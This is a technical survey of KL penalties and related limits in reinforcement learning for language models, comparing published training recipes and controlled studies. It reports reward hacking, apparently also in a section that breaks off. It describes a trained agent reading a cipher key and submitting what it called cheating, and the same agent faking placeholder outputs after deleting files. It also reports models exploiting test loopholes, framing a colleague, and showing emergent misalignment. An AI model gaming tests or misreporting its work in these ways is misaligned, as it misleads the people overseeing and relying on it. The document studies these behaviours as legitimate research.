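With ε at 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token in a good response once it has risen by 20%, or to lower the probability of a token in a bad response once it has fallen by 20%. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) explains that clipping blocks only updates that would move the policy further away and allows those that bring it back.

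Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total, because every new batch comes from the updated policy. If a token's probability rose by 20% with each batch, it could go from one in a million to near certainty in 76 batches, and large training runs last thousands of steps. In this respect, clipping resembles resetting the reference after every batch. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, also point out that a clipped policy can still exploit its reward after enough rounds, which is why RLHF adds the reference penalty.

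Keeping the current policy close to the sampling policy has become harder. To save time, developers often make several updates on each batch, or keep generating responses with an old copy of the policy while training continues. The fast software that generates responses can also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with identical parameters. When Shah and colleagues trained a model on samples from a policy many updates old, training without a reference penalty was unstable. Applying the penalty through either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss helped stabilize it, so the reference penalty can partly make up for stale samples.

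Methods from 2026 address this mismatch. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that PPO's ratio poorly measures how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.002%, the ratio is 2 and PPO blocks further increases, although the policy has barely changed. PPO allows a fall from 99% to 80%, where the ratio is 0.81, although 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. The paper's method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), instead estimates the divergence between the training and sampling policies at each token. It drops a token from the gradient if its divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would increase that divergence. The simplest version estimates divergence as the difference between the two policies' probabilities for the sampled token.

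Lambert groups DPPO with two methods from Chinese developers, IcePop in the GLM-5 model and a limit on log ratios in the Kimi models. Both also mask tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using the same threshold throughout a response, because small disagreements accumulate and an early one affects everything that follows. Its method sets a tighter limit the more the earlier part of the response has drifted.

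The *DeepSeek-V3.2* objective uses all of these kinds of limit. It clips the probability ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy, penalizes KL from the reference policy, and drops a whole response from the reward part of the update if it scored below average and the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated it. Only the reference penalty depends on where training began. A policy could stay within the other two limits at every step and still end up arbitrarily far from its pretrained behavior, although training on a model's own samples has some tendency to keep it close even without a penalty.

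### Training only a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits drift by restricting how the parameters can change. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. Sun and colleagues used it for RLHF on LLaMA 7B, training about 0.2% of the parameters.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the trained model won 48.2% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 46.7% with the standard one, at a β of 0.02. The supervised model it started from won 37%. Some other penalties did slightly better than none, including k3 in the reward, at 49.0%. Training with k3 in the reward collapsed for Shah and colleagues, so that failure may depend on a larger β, longer training or updates to all the weights. Sun and colleagues also found that PPO made responses less factual, and that LoRA largely avoided this.

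They suggest that LoRA made the penalty unnecessary because it leaves most of the model unchanged. They couldn't test this because they lacked the hardware to train the full model with and without the penalty. The runs were also short, with win rates leveling off after about 100 steps, so a reward model might have become easier to exploit with more training. Unlike clipping, LoRA keeps the model tied to its initial version throughout training, because every correction is added to the same frozen weights. But it doesn't limit KL divergence from the initial model, and a small change to the weights can greatly change what a model writes.

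## Why reasoning-model recipes weakened or dropped the penalty

Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In early 2024, one of the first recipes for training such a model on math set the KL coefficient β at 0.04. A year later the best-known recipe used 0.001, and by 2026 several prominent ones had no KL penalty. Nearly all the reasons developers gave were about performance, stability or compute.

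### DeepSeek shrinks the penalty and refreshes the reference

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Its responses were limited to 1,024 tokens and scored by a learned reward model. With the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.04, training made correct answers more common among the model's samples but didn't make the model more likely to find a correct answer at least once in many attempts. DeepSeek concluded that training had mostly promoted answers the model could already give, rather than adding new abilities.

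The reference could already change in the first GRPO recipe. DeepSeek also tried a version in which it retrained the reward model on the policy's latest responses and then made the current policy the new reference.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, went much further by training R1-Zero directly from a pretrained base model, without supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and they hoped to reach "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". This goal is nearly the opposite of keeping a model humanlike, though it concerns methods of reasoning rather than values.

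DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used a KL coefficient β of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the penalty tied the model to its pretrained version only during the first 400. By the last 400 steps, the reference had been through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. If every 400-step stretch had reached its optimum, the whole run would have been equivalent to using a single penalty against the pretrained model with β at about 0.00004.

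Guo and colleagues note that in PPO-based training, the penalty is part of the reward and adds up over the response, which may discourage long responses. For example, if each token adds 0.01 nats, a right answer earns 1 point, and β = 0.04, a response of 10,000 tokens loses 4 points and one of 1,000 tokens loses only 0.4, so a short wrong answer scores higher than a long right one. They use GRPO, which puts the penalty in the loss and so avoids this incentive to stop early. They also refresh the reference, because thousands of training steps can take the policy far from where it began, and they wanted to balance room for exploration against stability.

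The first stage of reinforcement learning for the full R1 model used the same β and the same schedule. Clipping also did little to restrain the model. Guo and colleagues set the clipping parameter ε to 10, so a token in a good response could become 11 times as likely within one batch before clipping took effect, compared with 1.2 times at the usual setting. For tokens in bad responses, clipping never takes effect at this setting.

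### DAPO removes the penalty

In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong removed the KL term in *DAPO*, an open recipe for training a 32-billion-parameter base model on math problems. They argue briefly that RLHF aims to align a model's behavior without moving too far from the initial model, but a model learning long reasoning can move very far from it, "thus this restriction is not necessary".

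As stated, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the fact that a policy would move far without a restriction is usually the reason for having one. A stronger version of the argument is that the model has to move far to learn, so a penalty would hold it back. But the researchers didn't test this. They report that the model's score on AIME 2024, a math competition for high school students, rose from 30 with ordinary GRPO to 50 as they added five changes one after another, but removing the penalty isn't one of those changes.

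DAPO raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% after finding that the usual limit held back unlikely tokens that might lead to new lines of reasoning. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one batch, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. A strong reverse KL penalty would have worked against this change, because reverse KL is most sensitive when something rare under the reference becomes common.

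### Recipes that kept it

NVIDIA kept a very small penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, with β at 0.0001 and occasional resets of the reference. DAPO and three other works had argued for removing the penalty because models naturally diverge from the reference when they train on long reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers thought this mostly applied to base models without supervised fine-tuning. They started from a small model that already wrote coherent reasoning, so staying near it made more sense. They credit the penalty with keeping outputs varied, stabilizing training, and limiting how much the policy overfits to misleading rewards. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual remedy for a loss of variety, had only delayed the problem.

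DeepSeek also kept a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the KL estimator and reportedly varies the penalty's strength by domain. This would be a sensible compromise, since the case for a penalty is much stronger when a learned model scores the responses than when a program checks a numerical answer.

### Agents and small budgets in 2026

By 2026 many developers were training models as agents, which use tools over many steps. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

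In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per task. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero in the final recipe.

Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) dropped the penalty in *Aryabhata 2* because the policy and the reference would not both fit in the memory of their two GPUs. They work for PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, and were training a 20-billion-parameter model to answer questions from university entrance exams.

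| Recipe | Date | β | Reference | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | 0.04 | Fine-tuned model; current policy in the iterative version | — |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | 0.001 | Latest policy, every 400 steps | Room to explore without losing stability |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0 | None | Long reasoning moves the model far from its start anyway |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | 0.0001 | Recent policy, after occasional resets | Stability and varied outputs |
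| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Reportedly varies by domain | — | — |
| GLM-5, according to Lambert | 2026 | 0 | None | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3, according to Lambert | Up to 2026 | 0 | None | — |
| *Aryabhata 2* | May 2026 | 0 | None | GPU memory |
| *TMAX* | June 2026 | 0 | None | Higher reward |

The values of β are not strictly comparable, because the recipes scale their rewards differently and may estimate KL differently. A recipe that sets β to 0.0001 and regularly resets the reference policy is probably closer in practice to one with no penalty than to the recipe in *DeepSeekMath*.

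### Does long reasoning require moving far from the start?

A policy can become much more accurate with little KL divergence from the reference. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. If all the problems were equally hard, a policy could achieve this with a KL of just under 1 nat, by giving the reference's correct responses more often and its incorrect ones less often. Problems that the reference almost never solves require more KL. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy needs about 6.9 nats to solve it every time, but at β = 0.001 the penalty would be only 0.007.

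But a neural network can't simply pick out its own correct responses. R1-Zero became more accurate by learning to write much longer responses, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Over thousands of tokens, changes like these could easily add up to a KL of hundreds of nats. If the penalty were part of the reward, a KL of 300 nats would subtract 12 points at β = 0.04, far more than the reward for a right answer. At β = 0.001, it would subtract 0.3 points. So the need to move far from a fixed reference is a good argument against a strong penalty but a weaker one against a small penalty.

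NVIDIA's distinction between base and fine-tuned models is plausible, since a base model has more to learn, but developers don't consistently follow it. R1-Zero started from a base model but used a KL penalty, and *TMAX* and *Aryabhata 2* used none despite starting from models with extensive post-training.

If NVIDIA is right, it is hard to use the penalty to preserve humanlike behavior without hindering reasoning. The penalty anchors a model most directly to human text when the reference is a base model, but that is also when it interferes most with learning to reason. When the reference is a fine-tuned reasoning model, the penalty interferes less, but it mainly preserves what that model learned in fine-tuning.

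### Is a checkable reward safe enough?

Much of the original case for the penalty was that a policy can exploit a learned reward model, and a program that checks a final answer is much harder to exploit. Of the reasons for weakening the penalty, only this one bears directly on safety.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. They had no program to check R1's answers for general helpfulness and harmlessness, so they used learned reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. They thus limited over-optimization by stopping early, and kept the KL coefficient β small. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty has much the same effect on true quality as early stopping.

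The argument is fairly strong for math. DAPO made the check even more reliable by rewriting problems so that every answer was a whole number. Answer keys contain mistakes, and Rastogi and colleagues discarded about 8% of their cleaned questions because a stronger model never reproduced the listed answer in up to 21 attempts. But a wrong key mostly adds noise, and it doesn't give the model a general trick for earning reward.

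The argument is much weaker for agents. Checking whether an agent has configured a server or repaired a program takes a set of tests, and tests can miss a lot. After creating 14,601 terminal tasks, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol look for flaws in them. It judged that 76% had tests a model could pass without fully completing the task, and that in another 11% the agent could read files containing the answer or the tests. It found no problem in only 8%. These are a model's judgments, not confirmed exploits, and the researchers then had the same model repair most of the flawed tasks. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, verifiable rewards can be unreliable.

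Agents don't necessarily need the penalty back. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish an honest solution from a cheat that passes the same tests, and better tests address the problem more directly. But a verifiable reward is a good reason to drop the penalty only where someone has checked how good the verification is.

### How much does a second model cost?

Computing the penalty requires running the reference on every response, and the reference is usually as large as the policy. This can be an obstacle for a team with two GPUs. Large developers have ways around it. DeepSeek's system, for example, loads the reference into GPU memory only to compute its probabilities, then moves it to ordinary memory or disk.

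Memory is also a weak reason for dropping the penalty in the one recipe where researchers cite it. Rastogi and colleagues used LoRA to train a correction that makes up 0.15% of all parameters, so the frozen original model was in memory the whole time. They could have computed the reference's probabilities by switching the correction off, which takes extra computation but doesn't require loading a second model. They may have had other reasons to leave the penalty out, or their software may not have supported switching the correction off.

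A developer who drops the penalty to save resources can still measure KL from time to time to see how far the policy has moved from the starting model, though measuring it doesn't constrain the policy. Lambert shows logs from a run on an OLMo base model in which β was zero and the software still recorded this KL.

### Can the penalty crowd out learning?

*RAGEN-2*, a study of reinforcement learning for agents, suggests one way the KL term could come to dominate the loss, as NVIDIA reported. According to the study, when rewards vary little, the learning signal from the task weakens and regularization terms, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, take over. The study also describes a failure it calls template collapse, in which a model's reasoning looks varied but follows fixed patterns that hardly depend on the question.

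In GRPO, if all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the reward has no effect on the update. Any KL term then acts alone and pulls the policy back toward the reference, however small β is. This happens on more prompts as the model improves, because it solves more of them every time.

Developers can address this problem without dropping the penalty. DAPO filters out prompts on which every response succeeds or every response fails, and NVIDIA adopted the same filter. The KL term still came to dominate the loss in NVIDIA's training, so those prompts can't be the whole explanation. NVIDIA responded by resetting the reference policy, which suggests the problem is at least as good a reason to adjust the penalty as to remove it.

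### The pressing problem in long agent tasks

Ivison and colleagues often saw training collapse after about 300 steps. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generation software and those computed by the training software. The instability didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns, but it grew after about 10 turns. Terminal tasks often take more than 20.

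Their remedies were numerical precision, more responses per prompt (32 instead of 8), and DPPO, which limits drift from the sampling policy. None of these uses the model's original behavior as a reference. Lambert, also a *TMAX* researcher, says that training now fails because of drift from the sampling policy, not drift from the initial model.

Tools may also make the reference less useful. In a developer blog post, Microsoft (2026) points out that a tool's output can put a model in a situation it would never have reached through its own writing. The reference often gives these situations a low probability, and Microsoft found that the resulting instability can build up over a long task without showing in the overall KL. A reference trained mostly on ordinary text may be a poor guide to the 30th step of a debugging session.

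This is a sound engineering reason to spend effort on the sampling policy, but it doesn't establish whether a model should stay near its original behavior. The implications for safety are also mixed, because the reference's guidance is least reliable in unusual situations deep in a task, where an agent is also most likely to have an opportunity to cheat or cause harm.

### What developers do about conduct instead

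When these developers explain why they set, weakened or removed the penalty, they don't discuss whether the model keeps humanlike values. *DAPO* comes closest. It acknowledges that RLHF is supposed to align a model without moving it far from where it began, but treats this as a concern specific to RLHF. NVIDIA's concern about misleading rewards is also relevant to safety, though NVIDIA discusses it as a matter of stable training.

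When developers wanted a particular behavior, they trained it directly. Guo and colleagues trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and used it to score both R1's reasoning and its answers. They rated the trained model as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its reasoning, or to avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned R1 on reasoning in a conversational style that uses "I", because users find this more engaging, though they warn that it could lead people to trust the model more than they should. R1's humanlike manner is partly a product decision that DeepSeek made after pretraining, so it is not good evidence that the model kept something human from its pretraining text.

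*Aryabhata 2* is a smaller example. When Rastogi and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model often gave the answer after its reasoning without explaining it to the student. They added a reward that gives full marks only if the final answer is at least 500 characters long and makes up 30% to 70% of the output.

Direct training of this kind is probably more effective than a KL penalty for any behavior that developers can name and measure, but it covers only those behaviors. The penalty was attractive because it might protect the many ordinary human inhibitions that nobody thinks to list, and none of these replacements does that.

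Ivison and colleagues looked for misconduct in their trained 9-billion-parameter model's benchmark runs, in what they call a light check, and found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the key from the program's internal data. It called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the solution anyway, on the grounds that the task didn't forbid it. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The researchers don't report the same check on the model before training or on one trained with a penalty, so these cases don't show that the missing penalty caused the misconduct.

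### What is unknown about closed models

These recipes all come from developers who published their methods. OpenAI's o1 started the wave of reasoning models in 2024, but the DAPO researchers complained that OpenAI's announcement concealed the key technical details of o1's training. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI trained o1 with a KL penalty.

The open recipes don't show whether the penalty was weakened or dropped for other closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google either. These companies may have better reward models, more thorough tests and more computing power than the teams described here, any of which could change whether the penalty is worth using. They may also care more about preserving a particular character. The coefficients that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 come from much smaller training runs with learned rewards and may not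 apply today.

Even if a company says it uses a KL penalty, readers can't judge how closely the penalty ties the model to its pretrained behavior without knowing the coefficient, the scale of the reward, which model serves as the reference, how often the company replaces it, and how the software computes the gradient. These details may also differ between stages of training. A company might, for example, use a penalty for conversation and none for math or code.

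## What has been observed with and without the penalty

Developers who drop the KL penalty rarely report what changed. The best evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which two training runs differ only in β. Models trained without a penalty provide much weaker evidence on their own, because their recipes usually differ from older ones in other ways too. Most controlled comparisons measure accuracy or training stability. A few measure general skills, and even fewer measure conduct.

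### Accuracy on the training task

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on math problems using three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.001). The first reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The second also favored short responses. The third, which they propose, added a bonus for responses that are much more probable under the model when the question is included in its input. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

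| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, no penalty | Length, β = 0.001 | Length, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.37% | 53.97% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned bonus | 54.13% | 53.31% | 602 | 560 |

All six runs improved on the base model's 41.48% accuracy by more than 11 points. Removing the penalty raised accuracy in two cases and lowered it in the third, each time by less than one point. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On the hardest benchmark, for example, the two runs with the plain correctness reward differed by three problems out of 933.

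This comparison is controlled, but the penalty is very weak. At β = 0.001, the penalty for a KL of 100 nats is a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Since the penalty makes so little difference to accuracy, it probably does little to preserve other behavior.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested much larger coefficients. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 grade-school math problems, with three runs at each value of β. The model answered 66.3% of test problems correctly before training. Accuracy rose to 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it was 61.3%, lower than before training. Compared with no penalty, the drop at β = 0.1 is about as large as the variation between runs, but the drops at the two higher values are clearly real.

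These two studies suggest that the penalty substantially reduces accuracy only when β is hundreds of times larger than in recipes like DeepSeek-R1's. The comparison is rough because the rewards have different scales and because grade-school problems may require less change to the model than long reasoning does.

### Training stability

In one case, a tiny penalty seems to have prevented a collapse. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are, with part of the reward given for following a required format. Training and the format reward both collapsed without a penalty, but training remained stable with β at 0.0001.

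The effect of such a small coefficient is surprising. One possible explanation is that in GRPO, the KL term is the only part of the loss that updates the model when all responses to a question earn the same reward. If a model deteriorates until all its responses fail, even a very small penalty could pull it back toward the reference, which could still produce usable answers. Liao and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they suggest that the penalty may be needed only for their kind of problem. Their controlled comparison consists of only one pair of training curves.

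A small penalty was less useful in *TMAX*, where it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

A run can also be stable without any penalty. The three penalty-free runs by Han and colleagues all finished normally. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on an OLMo base model with β set to zero, in which the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably. There was no matching run with a penalty, so this shows only that a penalty isn't always necessary. Whether one is needed probably depends on the task, the length of the responses and how well the training software works.

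### Skills outside the training task

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that accepts images, mostly on visual math and science questions. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the model scored 57.8 before training, 60.5 after training with a KL penalty and 64.1 after training without one. On a similar test, MathVerse, the scores were 35.0, 37.5 and 38.9.

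On general tests of image understanding, the model trained with the penalty did consistently better than the one trained without it, and its scores fluctuated less during training. The model without the penalty learned faster at first, but its MathVista score later declined while the other model's kept rising slowly. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting.

This controlled comparison supports the idea that a penalty protects skills, but the evidence that it harms reasoning is weaker than the overall scores suggest. The MathVista results include separate scores for four types of question. The penalty lowered the score on statistical questions from 78.1 to 69.4 but changed the other three by less than one point. If the penalty restrained reasoning in general, its effect should have been more even.

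Hong and colleagues got better results by varying the strength of the penalty. For a correct response to a question, they multiply β by

$$1 - e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

where d is the fraction of the model's responses to that question that were wrong. With eight responses per question, the penalty on a correct response has 74% of its normal strength if half of them were wrong, and 29% if seven were wrong. Wrong responses keep the full penalty. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1, higher than with either the ordinary penalty or none. After they added a rule against long wrong answers, the final model also outperformed the original on both general benchmarks, scoring 61.3 against 54.1 on one and 48.9 against 47.6 on the other.

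So the trade-off depends partly on where the penalty applies, and it isn't clear where it should. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* recommends nearly the opposite, applying the penalty to correct responses and letting training freely change wrong ones.

A penalty doesn't always protect skills either, since InstructGPT lost some despite having one. One difference is that Hong and colleagues' general benchmarks were fairly similar to their training data, as both consisted of questions about images, while InstructGPT lost skills that its training prompts rarely required.

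### Does training stay close without a penalty?

One argument for dropping the penalty is that reinforcement learning keeps a model fairly close to its starting point anyway, because it trains on the model's own samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

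Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but worsened the old skills, especially math. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the old scores. Lambert cites a similar contrast from another study, in which models learned to navigate using compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

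To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then continued training only on whether the digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many ways to solve the task. They then measured how much accuracy on clothing each network lost. The forward KL from the original network to the trained one, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in lost accuracy (R² = 0.96). Measures of how much the weights or internal activations had changed accounted for between 34% and 58%.

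The R² of 0.96, which Lambert also quotes, comes from a toy image task. For language models, the R² was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship but leaves room for other causes of forgetting.

Two further experiments support the idea that staying close to the original model is what limits forgetting. In the digit task, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels required the smallest KL and fine-tuned a network on it. This network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, they trained a language model only on its own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, and it changed about as little as with GRPO. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the model itself, rather than penalizing wrong answers, apparently kept the KL small.

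They also prove an idealized version of the result. With a pass-or-fail reward and under some technical conditions, training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that always succeed. One condition is that mixtures of allowed policies are also allowed, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

If a model keeps its skills after reinforcement learning with a penalty, the penalty may have contributed little, since Shenfeld and colleagues' models kept theirs without one. But if forgetting really does increase with KL, a penalty strong enough to reduce KL should also reduce forgetting. The researchers didn't test this, because none of their reinforcement learning runs had a penalty. The usual penalty also uses reverse KL rather than forward KL, though in the digit task reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

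Hong and colleagues' results suggest that training on a model's own samples isn't always enough, since their model did worse on general tests without the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models. They also didn't study training on samples from an older version of the policy, which is common in large runs.

Their benchmarks also barely measure values. The most relevant one, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, not whether it would lie to get a reward. And the policy closest to the starting model is not necessarily honest. In the earlier example of a hard programming task, the closest policy that always passes the tests cheats 91% of the time. Staying close to the starting model in this case would protect the model's other skills but make cheating its usual way of doing the task.

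### Language mixing

DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The reward made the language more consistent but slightly reduced performance.

R1-Zero's language mixing occurred during training with a weak KL penalty, so it isn't evidence of what happens when developers remove the penalty.

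R1-Zero's KL penalty was probably too weak to prevent it from switching languages mid-solution. If the reference policy would switch from English to Chinese in one of every 10,000 solutions, a policy that always switches adds about 9.2 nats of KL divergence, equivalent to only 0.009 units of reward at R1-Zero's β of 0.001. The rest of the response adds little, because the reference gives high probability to more Chinese after the switch. A much stronger penalty might keep a model in one language, but DeepSeek's experiment didn't test this because it varied the language reward and not β.

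### Emergent misalignment

None of the comparisons so far measures whether a model still behaves well. A few look for specific kinds of misconduct, which are easier to measure than values such as honesty or concern for others.

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that a model learns from narrow training. Betley and coauthors reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, in some cases suggesting self-harm or expressing racist views.

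Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one each about code, law, medicine and security. The original chat model was the reference. They then asked the trained models new questions from the same field and general questions unrelated to the training data. A judge model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

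| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

This controlled comparison is good evidence that a KL penalty can preserve conduct. A coefficient of 0.1 reduced misaligned answers to general questions by about 91%, and in a 32-billion-parameter model it reduced them from 30.3% to 2.8%. Mathematically, a small KL on training prompts guarantees nothing about other prompts, but the penalty protected the model's behavior on unrelated questions even though the researchers computed it only on the narrow training data.

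The table also shows that a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated almost two thirds of the incoherent answers but only about a fifth of the misaligned ones. (Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so some answers may have moved from one category to the other.) A developer who chose the coefficient by checking that the text still read well would have stopped at a value that left most of the misaligned answers in place.

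The last column measures how well the model learned what was in the training data. That data was harmful here, but Kaczér and colleagues want to know whether a company could offer customers fine-tuning with a penalty and still let them teach a model something new. At 0.03, the penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 40% with almost no effect on learning. At 0.1, it also nearly halved the narrow behavior that the data taught. At 1, the model learned almost nothing, so strong penalties prevented misalignment largely by preventing learning.

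The penalty also hindered learning on harmless tasks that conflicted with what the model already knew. The researchers invented an arithmetic task in which symbols change meaning, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the altered versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, accuracy stayed at 1% or below. But the penalty did not lower accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it.

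It is unclear how far these results apply to reinforcement learning, because the models learned from fixed examples instead of their own samples. When Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty with GRPO, they measured only math accuracy. The reference was also a chat model already trained to behave well, so the results show that a penalty can preserve that model's behavior, but not that it preserves values from pretraining. Most of the scores come from single runs.

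The protection may not last either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and coauthors, who found that a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment general again.

Another method worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in harmless examples equal to 5% of the training data. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by about 94% in the 7-billion-parameter model without weakening what it learned from the rest of the data. The method was less effective in the larger model unless they added more examples.

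### Reward hacking

A KL penalty can reduce reward hacking when a learned model gives the reward, as it did in the gradient-regularization experiments where a judge model graded math answers. It is less clear whether a penalty keeps a model from cheating on programming tests.

MacDiarmid and coauthors at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and varied the penalty (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. They trained each model at three values of the penalty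 coefficient β: 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

In a controlled comparison in reinforcement learning, the KL penalty did not reliably prevent cheating. All four models learned to cheat at most of the penalty values tested. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to cheat and later stopped.

The result isn't surprising given the size of the rewards. Passing the tests earned 4 points. If the reference would use a loophole once in a thousand attempts, always using it adds 6.9 nats of KL, a penalty of 0.14 points at β = 0.02. The prompt's description of the loopholes probably also made cheating more likely under the reference. A penalty many times stronger might have prevented the cheating, but it might also have kept the models from learning to solve the problems.

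The effect on broader misconduct is harder to judge. Golechha and colleagues combined several tests into one misalignment score, including whether a model would interfere with a system that monitors it and whether it would frame a colleague. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02, and it framed the colleague 18% of the time in both cases. The 32-billion-parameter model showed less misalignment with the higher penalty. Without a penalty, it scored 6.4% and framed the colleague 27% of the time.

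The control models, which trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed, were all trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02). So when a model trained without a penalty behaves worse than its control, the difference could come from the cheating, the missing penalty or both.

The researchers also ran experiments in which models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, instead of the prompt. Some of these models behaved much worse, and one framed the colleague 65% of the time. The researchers trained all of them without a KL penalty (β = 0), so the results don't show what a penalty would have changed.

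Models also cheat when trained with a penalty. Liao and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes left out the observations it was supposed to write before answering, but still earned the reward for correct formatting. When they added a reward for length, the model padded its responses with extra empty tags. Their default β was 0.0001, a very weak penalty, so these results don't show whether a stronger one would have helped.

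### Cheating without saying so

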